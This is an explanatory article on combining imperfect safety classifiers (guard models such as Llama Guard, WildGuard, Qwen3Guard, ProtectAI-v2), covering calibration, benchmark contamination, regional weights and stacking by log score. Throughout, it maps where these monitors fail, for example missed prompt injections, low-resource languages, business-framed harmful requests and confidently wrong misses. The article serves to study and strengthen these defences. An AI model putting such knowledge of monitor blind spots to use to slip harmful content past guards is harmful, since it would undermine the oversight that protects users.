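# Combining imperfect safety classifiers with prompt-dependent weights, and how far to trust reliability estimates from few labels

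## What safety classifiers report, and why several are combined

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies that run language models use these classifiers, also called guard models or guardrails, to check the user's prompt before the main model answers and the reply before the user sees it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron guards. They all make mistakes, but on different kinds of text, so combining several may work better than using any one alone. The standard way to combine them is stacking, which means learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each classifier's output. The weights can stay the same for every prompt or change with the prompt. Weights that change are more flexible, but it is hard to tell when they capture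 real differences between classifiers and when they only fit noise in a small number of labels.

### Outputs, thresholds and two kinds of error

OpenAI's moderation service is typical. For each text it returns an overall flag and, for each harm category (harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that rules built on them may need adjusting when the company upgrades the underlying model. A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts with that score are harmful.

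Other classifiers return words. Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. With a numerical score, the operator picks a threshold $t$ and flags every text that scores at least $t$. Choosing between Qwen3Guard's modes amounts to choosing between two thresholds.

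At any threshold, a classifier can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate. The small detector PromptGuard-86M came close to flagging everything on one task in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), with high recall and a false positive rate of 95%.

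Many comparisons combine both errors into one number, the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Two guards with similar F1 scores can still differ widely in how often they flag harmless text. In the developers' own tests in *Exstill* (2026), Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on English prompts and on three other aggregates. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8%, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B.

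Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful to begin with. Take a classifier with recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a test set that is half harmful, 95% of what it flags is harmful. ToxicChat, a widely used set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, is only about 7% toxic. Out of 10,000 prompts with that mix, the same classifier flags 630 of the 700 harmful ones and 465 of the 9,300 harmless ones, so precision drops to 58%. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

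$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The base rate also depends on whether the classifier judges prompts or prompt-response pairs. In the corpus used in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs are harmful, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. At a base rate of 3.66%, the classifier above would have a precision of about 41%.

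### Where the classifiers differ

A region is a set of similar prompts. An operator can draw regions by topic, language, format or source, or by closeness in an embedding, a numerical representation that places texts of similar meaning near each other. A classifier's quality can vary a good deal between regions. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran Llama Guard models on prompts that ask for misinformation. Llama Guard 3 flagged under 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while its rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. In *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), three Llama Guard models caught only 48% to 51% of unsafe prompts from an education setting. The misses included a request for help cheating on a maths test. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a single classifier's quality by harm category, measured as the area under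 its precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that spread probably comes from base rates, since an equally good classifier tends to score lower on a rare category.

False positives have their own geography. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a guard that took fictional role-play dialogue for real danger because a character mentioned "victims" and "murder". In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of IBM's Granite guard on harmless prompts rose from 1.77% with one suspicious trigger word to 10.62% with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.54%, and ShieldGemma stayed at 0% throughout. (The 3.54% is four prompts, which gives an idea of how little data can sit behind a regional figure.)

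Sometimes the cause is the list of harms that a developer had in mind. Llama-Guard-3-1B's 14 categories do not include prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in a model's input. It therefore scored an F1 of 0 on one task in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

The case for combining classifiers rests mainly on evidence that their ranking changes from region to region. If one classifier were the best in every region, the operator could usually run that one alone, despite its weak spots.

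In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 guards on the same prompts, replies and reasoning traces (the intermediate text that some models write before answering). WildGuard had a higher F1 than a guard called Octopus on prompts, 86.4 to 82.6, but a lower one on reasoning traces, 59.6 to 80.1. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 scored about the same on English prompts, at 69.3 and 69.1, but differed by 17 points on Chinese ones. Three language models supplied the labels by majority vote, which makes a guard that tends to classify text as those models do score somewhat higher than it should, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a 20-point reversal.

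*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) compared eleven guards on twelve test sets, and no guard came first on more than four. GLiNER-Guard-Omni, which came tenth on average, was the best at spotting jailbreaks in ToxicChat. Stepanov and Smechov built four of the eleven guards and trained them partly on data from the Aegis and WildGuard collections. Those four guards came first on four test sets, three of which are from the same collections. Without them, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 leads on six test sets and three other guards share the remaining six, so there is a clearer favourite but still no guard that is best on every test set.

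Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, did this work in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among the models tested. It ran every model on the same 7,232 prompts from three public test sets, and charted recall separately from the share of safe prompts that each model lets through. It concludes that there is "no single best guardrail", because the relative importance of misses and false alarms is very different for a children's product and a creative writing tool. This would be a reason to choose thresholds carefully even if the guards ranked the same in every region.

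### ExpGuard and specialised fields

Some of the largest gaps appear in professional language. A request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know that a haircut in finance is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier and a test set around cases like this in *ExpGuard*. They work at the Korean university KAIST and at KakaoBank, which funded the project.

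They gathered 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts based on them. Three other language models then assigned each text a harm category, and they kept a text only if at least two models agreed on the exact category. The test set has 2,275 items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Co-authors with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the models (on prompts, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.89), but no expert checked the medical or legal labels.

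| F1 on the ExpGuard test set | Prompts, all fields | Replies, finance | Replies, medicine | Replies, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5 on the same prompts, compared with 79.0 on OpenAI's own public test set. Neither of the two general-purpose guards in the table is better throughout. WildGuard scores higher on prompts, and Llama Guard 3 scores higher on financial and medical replies. WildGuard also leads on legal replies, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

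ExpGuard leads every column, but there are reasons not to rely on it alone. WildGuard beats it on prompts in two general test sets, by 94.5 to 92.9 on XSTest and 88.7 to 86.1 on WildGuardTest. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialised data, its F1 on specialised prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. The specialised data came out of the same pipeline as the test set, so some of ExpGuard's advantage may come from training on GPT-4o's way of writing a harmful finance question. It is not known how much of the advantage carries over to what bankers and patients actually type.

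### Held-out data and distribution shift

The existing classifiers that the operator wants to combine are called base classifiers. Their weights must be fitted on held-out data, meaning labelled texts that no base classifier was trained on. A classifier appears more accurate than it is on its own training texts, so fitting the weights to those texts would make its weight too large.

Held-out data from familiar sources can still mislead, because later prompts may differ from the ones used for fitting, a difference called distribution shift. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, assembled 32,460 labelled conversations from nine sources, trained guards on seven of them, and tested the guards on unused texts from those seven and on the two remaining sources. On familiar sources, Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 3 were nearly tied, with F1 of 91.3 and 90.5.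 On unfamiliar ones, they scored 36.9 and 66.1. The share of harmful texts may differ between the two tests, so the size of each guard's drop is not quite a fair measure. Comparing the guards with each other is fair because both were tested on the same texts, and Qwen3Guard-8B went from less than one point ahead on familiar sources to 29 points behind on unfamiliar ones.

### A small case with two classifiers

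Suppose an operator has two classifiers, A and B, and two regions, role-play and source code. Code is a plausible region of its own. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites tests in which thirteen coding models refused to explain harmful software far more reliably than they refused to write it, though that concerns the models' own refusals and is only a hint about classifiers. Let each region have 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, with these invented error rates:

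| | A: recall, false positive rate | A: misses, false alarms | B: recall, false positive rate | B: misses, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90%, 5% | 10, 45 | 70%, 20% | 30, 180 |
| Source code | 60%, 10% | 40, 90 | 90%, 4% | 10, 36 |
| Both | | 50, 135 | | 40, 216 |

Used alone, A misses more harmful prompts than B, but B raises more false alarms. Using A for role-play and B for code gives 20 misses and 81 false alarms, fewer of each than either classifier gives alone.

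To write this down in general, let $x$ be a text and let there be $K$ base classifiers, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$. Classifier $k$ gives the text a score $s_k(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the combination gives that classifier a weight $w_k(x)$. The combined score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, s_k(x).$$

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the combined score also stays between 0 and 1. With fixed weights, $w_k(x)$ is the same number $w_k$ for every text. With input-dependent weights, a function called the gate computes them from features of the prompt. Routing is the extreme case, where the gate sends the prompt to one or a few classifiers and gives the others a weight of zero, as in the example above.

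A villain's harmless speech in a role-play and a harmful request for code might both get 0.10 from A and 0.80 from B. Any fixed weights would give both texts the same combined score, so any threshold would get one of them wrong. If a gate recognises role-play and gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, the speech scores 0.17. If it reverses those weights for code, the request scores 0.73, and a threshold of 0.5 gets both right.

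### The price of letting weights vary

The gate in that example worked because the error rates in the table were known, but an operator has to estimate them from labels. If 7% of 2,000 labelled prompts are harmful, the operator has 140 harmful prompts for estimating each classifier's overall recall. If those are spread evenly over 20 regions, each region has seven, and catching or missing one of them changes a classifier's measured recall there by 14 percentage points. A can then easily look better than B in a region where it is worse, and weights fitted to that region will wrongly favour A.

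Dividing prompts into finer regions therefore lets the weights match real differences between classifiers more closely, but leaves fewer labels for estimating each difference. One compromise between a single set of weights and a separate set for each region is partial pooling, which pulls each region's estimate towards the average of all regions. The right amount of pooling depends on how much the classifiers' strengths actually vary between regions, which the operator has to estimate from the same labels.

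## Preparing scores, labels and regions

Take an invented operator who has labelled 2,000 prompts and sorted them into four regions:

| Region | Prompts | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 1,200 | 240 | 960 |
| Role-play | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Source code | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| A low-resource language | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| All | 2,000 | 462 | 1,538 |

Mistakes in the scores, labels or regions distort the weights. Before fitting any, the operator has to check that no classifier has memorised the labelled prompts, that all the scores are on one scale and that all the labels follow one policy. The regions also have to be based on something other than the classifiers' errors.

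### Scores on texts the classifiers never saw

If the operator trains one of the base classifiers, out-of-fold prediction lets them use the same 2,000 prompts to train it and to fit the weights. The operator splits the prompts into, say, five folds of 400, trains the classifier on four folds and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been scored. Each prompt then has a score from a version of the classifier that wasn't trained on it. The operator fits the weights to these scores and trains a final version of the classifier on all 2,000 prompts for deployment.

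When prompts come from a few sources, it is safer to keep each source in a single fold, along with any near-duplicates, than to assign prompts to folds at random. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. With random folds, the AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was above 0.99 for every model. When Fomin left out whole datasets instead, it was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's formatting. Fomin does not conclude that this caused the gap, because removing 14 such shortcuts hardly changed the AUC.

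Operators can rarely get out-of-fold predictions from a downloaded guard. They would have to retrain it once per fold, without that fold's prompts or any copies of them in the original training data, and developers seldom publish enough for that. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes a prompt-injection detector, counts 22 training datasets but names only seven. The best substitute is to run the guard on text that was not public when the developer trained it, such as the operator's own recent traffic or newly written prompts.

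### Memorised benchmarks

Suppose guard M was trained on a public benchmark. It catches 99% of the harmful prompts there but only 60% of new ones, while guard H catches 85% of both, and their false positive rates are equal. Fitting weights to the benchmark will give M most of the weight, and the combination will miss close to 40% of new harmful prompts, where H alone would miss 15%. More labels from the same benchmark will make these weights look more certain without correcting them. If the weights vary by region and the benchmark supplies most of the role-play prompts but few of the others, M will also appear to be especially good at role-play prompts.

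Researchers call this overlap between training and test data contamination. It is easy to find when the training data are available. *Baszta* (2026) compared public benchmarks with the training data of its Polish safety classifier, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. The training data contained 899 of the 900 texts in one benchmark and 765 of the 900 in an adversarial version of it, so it excluded both benchmarks. Exact matching misses edited copies, but searching for shared runs of words can catch some of them. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) used that method on a guard's training data and found no run of ten or more words in common with the test tasks.

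An operator without access to a model's training data can check whether the model has memorised a test item by giving it the first part and comparing its continuation with the real one. *PromptArmor* (2025) applied this test to GPT-4.1 with a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, and 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to count as memorised. The test only works on models that write text, so it can't be used on a detector like Protect AI's that returns only a score.

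Comparing accuracy on public and new prompts gives less direct evidence. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but 33.8% on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

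Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because the two sets have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 and 10. A guard that flagged everything would score 93% on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B flags little, so most of its correct classifications are of harmless prompts, and the new set has few of those. Its recall, calculated from Young's totals, was about 22% on the public prompts and at least 19% on the new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the change of mix. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, because its recall fell from about 90% to somewhere between 29% and 36%.

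Memorisation is one possible reason. Young concedes that the study cannot prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style and may lean towards styles that Young expected to succeed. Some hardly look harmful, such as one in which somebody who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. If Qwen3Guard has memorised public prompts, the operator can measure its true quality with fresh prompts of the same kinds, but if it is weak on business framing, the operator needs labelled prompts with that framing. In both cases, weights fitted to the public prompts would give it too much influence on the new ones.

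### GuardNet's perfect score and its zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reversal for Protect AI's detector, ProtectAI-v2. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, a public set. The 50 prompts were a mix of injections, harmless requests and jailbreaks, which use tricks such as role-play to get around a model's safety training. Neves and colleagues take the drop in F1 as evidence of memorisation.

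I think a change of task explains the zero better.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) introduced JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 plain requests for help with misuse and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the matching harmless request is about businesses that have misused donations. Protect AI built the detector to find prompt injection, and JBB-Behaviors contains none. Fomin ran the same detector on plain harmful requests from two older collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and it flagged none of them. JBB-Behaviors takes some of its items from those two collections, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*.

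The zero also cannot be the best F1 over all thresholds, although Neves and colleagues describe it that way. Half of the prompts are harmful, so flagging everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a fixed threshold. The perfect score is harder to interpret because, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, the model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced well-known attacks. A detector could do well on those whether or not it had memorised any text.

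Fomin's tests show how much detectors can differ by type of attack:

| Share flagged | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Injections hidden in outside data | 8.0% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 100% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts | 4.2% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

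The 100% for ProtectAI-v2 may be too high, because all the password attempts came with the same system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and Protect AI warns that its detector raises false alarms on system prompts. Still, a zero on plain harmful requests is no reason to discard the detector. An operator who wants to stop both injections and harmful requests would do better to give it weight on some prompts and none on others.

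### Putting scores on one scale

A weighted sum treats a 0.9 from one classifier as the same amount of evidence as a 0.9 from another with the same weight, so the two scores should mean the same thing, but often they do not. A guard built on a language model typically outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator computes a score from the model's probabilities for the two words. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found no clear evidence that such scores are calibrated. It also notes that some commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, return no score. For those services, the operator can replace each verdict with the share of held-out texts receiving that verdict that were harmful. The operator can do the same with Qwen3Guard's three labels.

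For numerical scores there are three common methods. Two of them work on the log-odds of a score $s$, which are $\ell = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the score with

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell + b)}}.$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, where a temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. In both cases, the operator chooses the parameters that give the highest average log score on held-out labels. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct more complicated distortions but needs more labels, and a separate curve for the low-resource language would rest on 12 harmful prompts. With 2,000 labels in all, it makes sense to start with one Platt curve per classifier, fitted to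 all regions together.

The corrections can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators and found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for one model to 9.0 for another. At those temperatures, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 for the first model and 0.62 for the second. Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on held-out texts from the same data.

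Temperature scaling cannot reorder a classifier's scores or move one across 0.5. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), the attacks that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.0107, which a temperature of 3 would raise to 0.18. Platt scaling can move scores across 0.5 through $b$, but it also keeps their order as long as $a$ is positive. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that isotonic regression amounts to a lookup table when a classifier's scores take only a few distinct values. Calibration can still change a combination's decisions, because rescaling one classifier's scores changes how much the differences between them affect the sum.

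A calibrated score also depends on the base rate. In the running example 23% of the labelled prompts are harmful, perhaps because the operator went looking for harmful ones. If the share in live traffic is 7%, as in ToxicChat, the operator has to multiply the odds of harm by

$$\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.231/0.769} \approx 0.25,$$

which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.2. This assumes that the harmful prompts in the sample resemble those in live traffic, and likewise for the harmless ones.

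Finally, the scores have to be about the same event. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to estimate the chance that a reply will turn out unsafe, given its first few words. Models answer many malicious prompts safely, so this guard's scores could be perfectly calibrated for replies but far too low as estimates of the chance that the prompt is harmful.

### Calibration under attack

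A calibration curve that fits ordinary prompts may fail on attacks. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups texts into bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict and compares that confidence with the share of verdicts that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ texts fall in bin $m$.

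The early study *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%. Its ECE was 6.3% on plain HarmBench prompts but 34.9% on a HarmBench set with jailbreaks, even though its F1 there was 92.8%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. If both figures describe the same prompts, the rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, which a temperature above 1 would lower further.

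Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and on plain HarmBench prompts it rose to 8.2%. The guards in the study are now old, but newer results are similar. In *From Detection to Decision*, the ECE of Prompt Guard 2 on a mixture of shifted test sets was still 0.571 after temperature scaling.

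In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how confident detectors are when they miss an attack. Biswas set the thresholds of ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard injection dataset, then kept those thresholds fixed on other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was always between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas notes that the thresholds partly guarantee this, since any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 has a confidence above 0.996. But the average scores of the missed attacks were often well below the threshold, so most were not near misses.

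For the larger Prompt Guard 2, on documents with harmful instructions inserted, Biswas reports an ECE of 0.062 over all texts and 0.907 on the attacks alone. The first figure is low mainly because only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks. Even if the detector had given every attack a score of zero, the attacks could have added only about 0.07 to the ECE. The second figure shows that the average attack got a score of only about 0.09, but it doesn't by itself show that the detector is poorly calibrated. A detector that gave all 838 texts a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated overall and would still have an ECE of 0.93 on the attacks alone.

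How stacking should treat a classifier depends on whether new labels could be used to fix its scores. Biswas also tested instructions that make a model do something harmless but unwanted, such as answering in emoji. ProtectAI-v2 missed 69% of these, and a general language model acting as a judge missed 81%. However, the judge's AUC was 0.91, so its scores still separated attacks from harmless documents, and a threshold suited to these texts would have caught many more. The judge therefore needs recalibrating for such texts. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. No rescaling that keeps the order of its scores can fix that, so it needs a lower weight on these texts.

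### One definition of harm

Datasets and guards disagree about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds more disagreement about prompts than about replies. Some benchmarks label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely. Datasets also differ in which harms they cover, and some include copyright or unauthorised advice while others do not (*DynaGuard*, 2025). If the operator pools the labels, a guard loses weight in any region where most labels come from a dataset with a different policy.

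The operator therefore needs one written policy, and has to check each borrowed dataset against it category by category, relabelling or dropping whatever does not fit. Skipping this check can make correct decisions look like failures. Biswas at first counted every instruction in an injection dataset as an attack, including requests to recommend a book. The detectors seemed to be confidently labelling attacks as safe, but many of these "attacks" were requests that a guard is arguably right to let through. Biswas removed those categories before computing the results above.

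Guards do not always follow a policy they are given, so giving each guard the operator's policy, though simpler, may not be enough. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard received the social network Bluesky's moderation policy, which defines rude content, but often passed targeted insults anyway. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same company, followed the policy correctly. Such a mismatch can justify regional weights. If a guard's built-in policy is laxer on insults than the operator's, the guard will probably keep missing them, and a gate can learn to rely on it less for insults.

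### Drawing regions before looking at errors

The operator should define the regions before finding out which classifier does well where. Suppose the operator searches 20 groups of prompts for differences between two classifiers. Each group has 12 harmful prompts, and each classifier has a 75% chance of catching any one of them, with independent errors. The chance that one classifier catches at least four more than the other in at least one group is about 87%. If the operator made that group a region, the weights there would favor one classifier because of luck.

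It must also be possible to tell which region a prompt belongs to when it arrives, without knowing its label. Regions can be defined by language, the presence of code or the product the prompt came through. Type of attack usually doesn't work, because identifying it requires telling a jailbreak from harmless role-play, which is what the classifiers are meant to do.

If regions are based on the source of a prompt, a gate could learn which sources are harmful instead of which classifiers are reliable. In Fomin's collection, 11 of the 17 datasets left after two similar ones were merged were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a simple model could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Regions based on broad topics can hide large differences in how well a classifier performs. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but Fomin's main classifier caught 90.8%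 of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when the dataset being tested was left out of training.

Distance between embeddings doesn't reliably predict whether detectors will fail either. Biswas trained a model to tell the original attacks from three new sets of attacks by their embeddings, and it succeeded almost perfectly on all three, even though the detectors handled one of them, a set of jailbreaks, well. That set is also one of the seven training datasets that Protect AI names, so ProtectAI-v2 may have seen those prompts before. An operator can still use clusters of embeddings as regions, but needs labels to find out whether the classifiers rank differently in them.

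In the running example, the operator uses fixed rules to assign each prompt to one region, checking first for the low-resource language, then for code, then for role-play. Everything else is everyday chat. A role-play in the low-resource language therefore goes to the language region. That region has only 12 harmful prompts, so any interval around a classifier's recall there will be wide. Merging the region into everyday chat would not solve this, because those 12 would be only 5% of the harmful prompts in the merged region, and a classifier could miss all of them with little effect on its measured recall. It is better to keep the region separate for measurement, even if it later shares its weights with the others.

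## Fitting one set of weights for all prompts

The simplest way to combine the classifiers is to use the same weights in every region. The operator uses the calibrated scores and labels of all 2,000 prompts to find the weights that perform best over the whole collection. Regional weights are worth using only if they perform better than these.

### From picking a winner to combining

People with several models for one task usually tested each on data it had not seen and kept the one with the lowest error. In *Stacked Generalization*, Wolpert (1992) called this "winner-takes-all" and proposed combining the models instead. For every labelled example, Wolpert's method collects predictions from versions of the models trained without that example, then trains another model to predict the right answers from them. Picking a winner is the special case where this extra model can only copy one model's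 predictions. Wolpert thought almost any real-world problem would benefit from the method, but admitted in a footnote that one of the models alone will sometimes do better.

The statistician Leo Breiman turned the idea into a practical method in 1996 by making the extra model a weighted sum. Unrestricted weights tended to overfit, because models that predict the same thing mostly agree, and the weights can end up fitting tiny differences between them. If two guards give nearly identical scores on the fitting data, weights of 5 and −4 do about as well there as weights of 1 and 0. But if a new prompt gets 0.6 from the first guard and 0.5 from the second, weights of 5 and −4 give a combined score of 1.0 instead of 0.6.

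According to Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on forbidding negative weights because that seemed to work best. Breiman explained that non-negative weights that add up to 1 keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest individual predictions. However, Breiman did not force the weights to add up to 1, because doing so made little difference and their sum was close to 1 anyway.

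Breiman was predicting quantities. The restriction to non-negative weights matters less for yes-or-no questions, according to *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011, reissued from 1999). Ting and Witten stacked a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets, and the error rates were almost the same with and without negative weights. They still recommended non-negative weights because these are easier to interpret. A safety team has another reason to use them, because a negative weight lowers the combined score when a guard's score for harm rises.

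Ting and Witten found that it matters much more to stack probabilities rather than class labels. The weighted sum beat the best single model on nine of ten datasets and tied on the other when it used probabilities, but won on only five and lost on two when it used class labels. An operator who combines guards' "safe" and "unsafe" labels when scores are available is probably losing part of the benefit.

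### The log-score objective

Let $p_{k,i}$ be the probability that classifier $k$ gives to the true label of prompt $i$. That is its score if the prompt is harmful, and 1 minus its score if the prompt is harmless. Stacking by log score chooses the weights that solve

$$\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_{k,i}\Bigr),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

Least squares under the same two constraints is a typical choice in general-purpose software, according to the guide to one such package, *pystacked* (2022). *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) generally recommends the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. This seems about right for a safety classifier. Giving the true label a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while giving it 0.01 incurs a penalty of 4.6.

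Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with two classifiers and four prompts:

| Probability given to the true label | A | B | Equal weights | Stack (0.28 on A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Mean log score | −0.583 | −0.446 | −0.442 | −0.432 |

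A is excellent on two prompts but does badly on the third, and that one mistake accounts for most of its poor average. The best weight on A is about 0.28. To find it, the operator can start from equal weights and repeatedly apply the update

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k,i}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,i}},$$

which raises the weight of any classifier whose probabilities are, on average, higher than the combination's. The first step takes A from 0.5 to 0.476, and later steps carry it down to 0.28. The objective is concave, so there is no false peak to get stuck on. A general optimiser works too. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) uses one to weight classifiers that look for image models specialised in producing child abuse imagery, and writes the weights as a softmax (exponentials divided by their sum) so that they stay positive and add up to 1.

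The gain is modest. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the true label is 0.640 for B alone and 0.649 for the stack. Four prompts are also far too few to fit even one weight, and a stack always scores at least as well as its best member on the data used for fitting. Overfitting is a much smaller worry with 2,000 prompts and a handful of classifiers.

Common kinds of prompts also have the most influence on the weights, because each prompt contributes one term to the objective. In the running example, everyday chat supplies 60% of the terms and the low-resource language supplies 3%, so even a large difference between the classifiers in that language would barely change the weights.

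### Reading the weights

The classifier with the largest weight need not be the best one on its own, as Yao points out. Suppose A assigns the true label a probability of 0.99 on 80% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest, while B is uninformative and assigns 0.5 on every prompt. Because A's mistakes are so confident, its mean log score is −1.39, compared with −0.69 for B. The stack puts about 0.60 of the weight on A and scores −0.51, because mixing in B reduces A's overconfidence. If the operator had first recalibrated A to assign the true label 0.8 on the 80% of prompts it gets right and 0.2 on the rest, A alone would have scored −0.50 and B would have received no weight. An odd-looking weight may therefore be a sign that a classifier's scores still need calibrating.

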